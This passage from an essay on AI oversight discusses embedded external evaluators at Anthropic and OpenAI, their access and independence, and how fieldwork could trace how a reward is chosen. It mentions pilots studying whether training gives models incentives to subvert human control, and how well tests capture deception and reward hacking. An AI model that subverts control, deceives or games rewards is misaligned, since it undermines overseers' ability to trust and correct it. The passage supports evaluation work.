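Any of these designs would need a company's cooperation, and two frontier laboratories have recently let outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in the company's offices on its equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

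Embedded evaluation and fieldwork have overlapping purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release misses risks that arise earlier, and that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around the model. Apollo was seeking to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the field studies support its point about procedures.

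Two of the pilots at OpenAI are closely related to the study of misspecification. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. To do this, they will have to look at what the training rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. The tests are proxies for that behaviour, so the review concerns whether a proxy matches its construct.

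The evaluators should have enough time to observe. Six weeks of full-time work is about 240 hours per person, compared with the 160 hours that Chandhiramowuli spent at the Indian centres. Unlike many ethnographers, they also have the technical knowledge to recognise an important change in the code. However, they have come to answer questions about risk, and they can answer many of them from tests and data without attending the meeting where somebody chose a reward. Annotators often work for contractors in other places, so an evaluator in the laboratory can read their labels but will not see them watching a timer.

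Critics doubt that the evaluators have enough access or independence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme far weaker than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators. Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority and some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

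Those ties are a more serious problem for an auditor than for an ethnographer, who needs people's trust to learn what they would not tell an inspector. An embedded evaluator has to do both jobs. Engineers who know that a report could embarrass their employer may discuss rejected alternatives less freely than they would with a researcher who cannot affect the company's reputation for safety.

Field studies can also be hard to publish in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. A company could easily object to publishing details of a reward or a training dataset for the same reason. METR was still able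 to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the limits on its own work at OpenAI.

An embedded team could supply much of the missing observation if one member followed a single reward from first proposal to training run, kept an ethnographic audit trail and visited the contractor that provided the labels. The laboratory might redact the reward itself, but it would have less reason to redact how the reward was chosen, for example that its developers considered three versions, picked the one that needed the fewest new labels, and never asked the annotators whether they understood the instructions.
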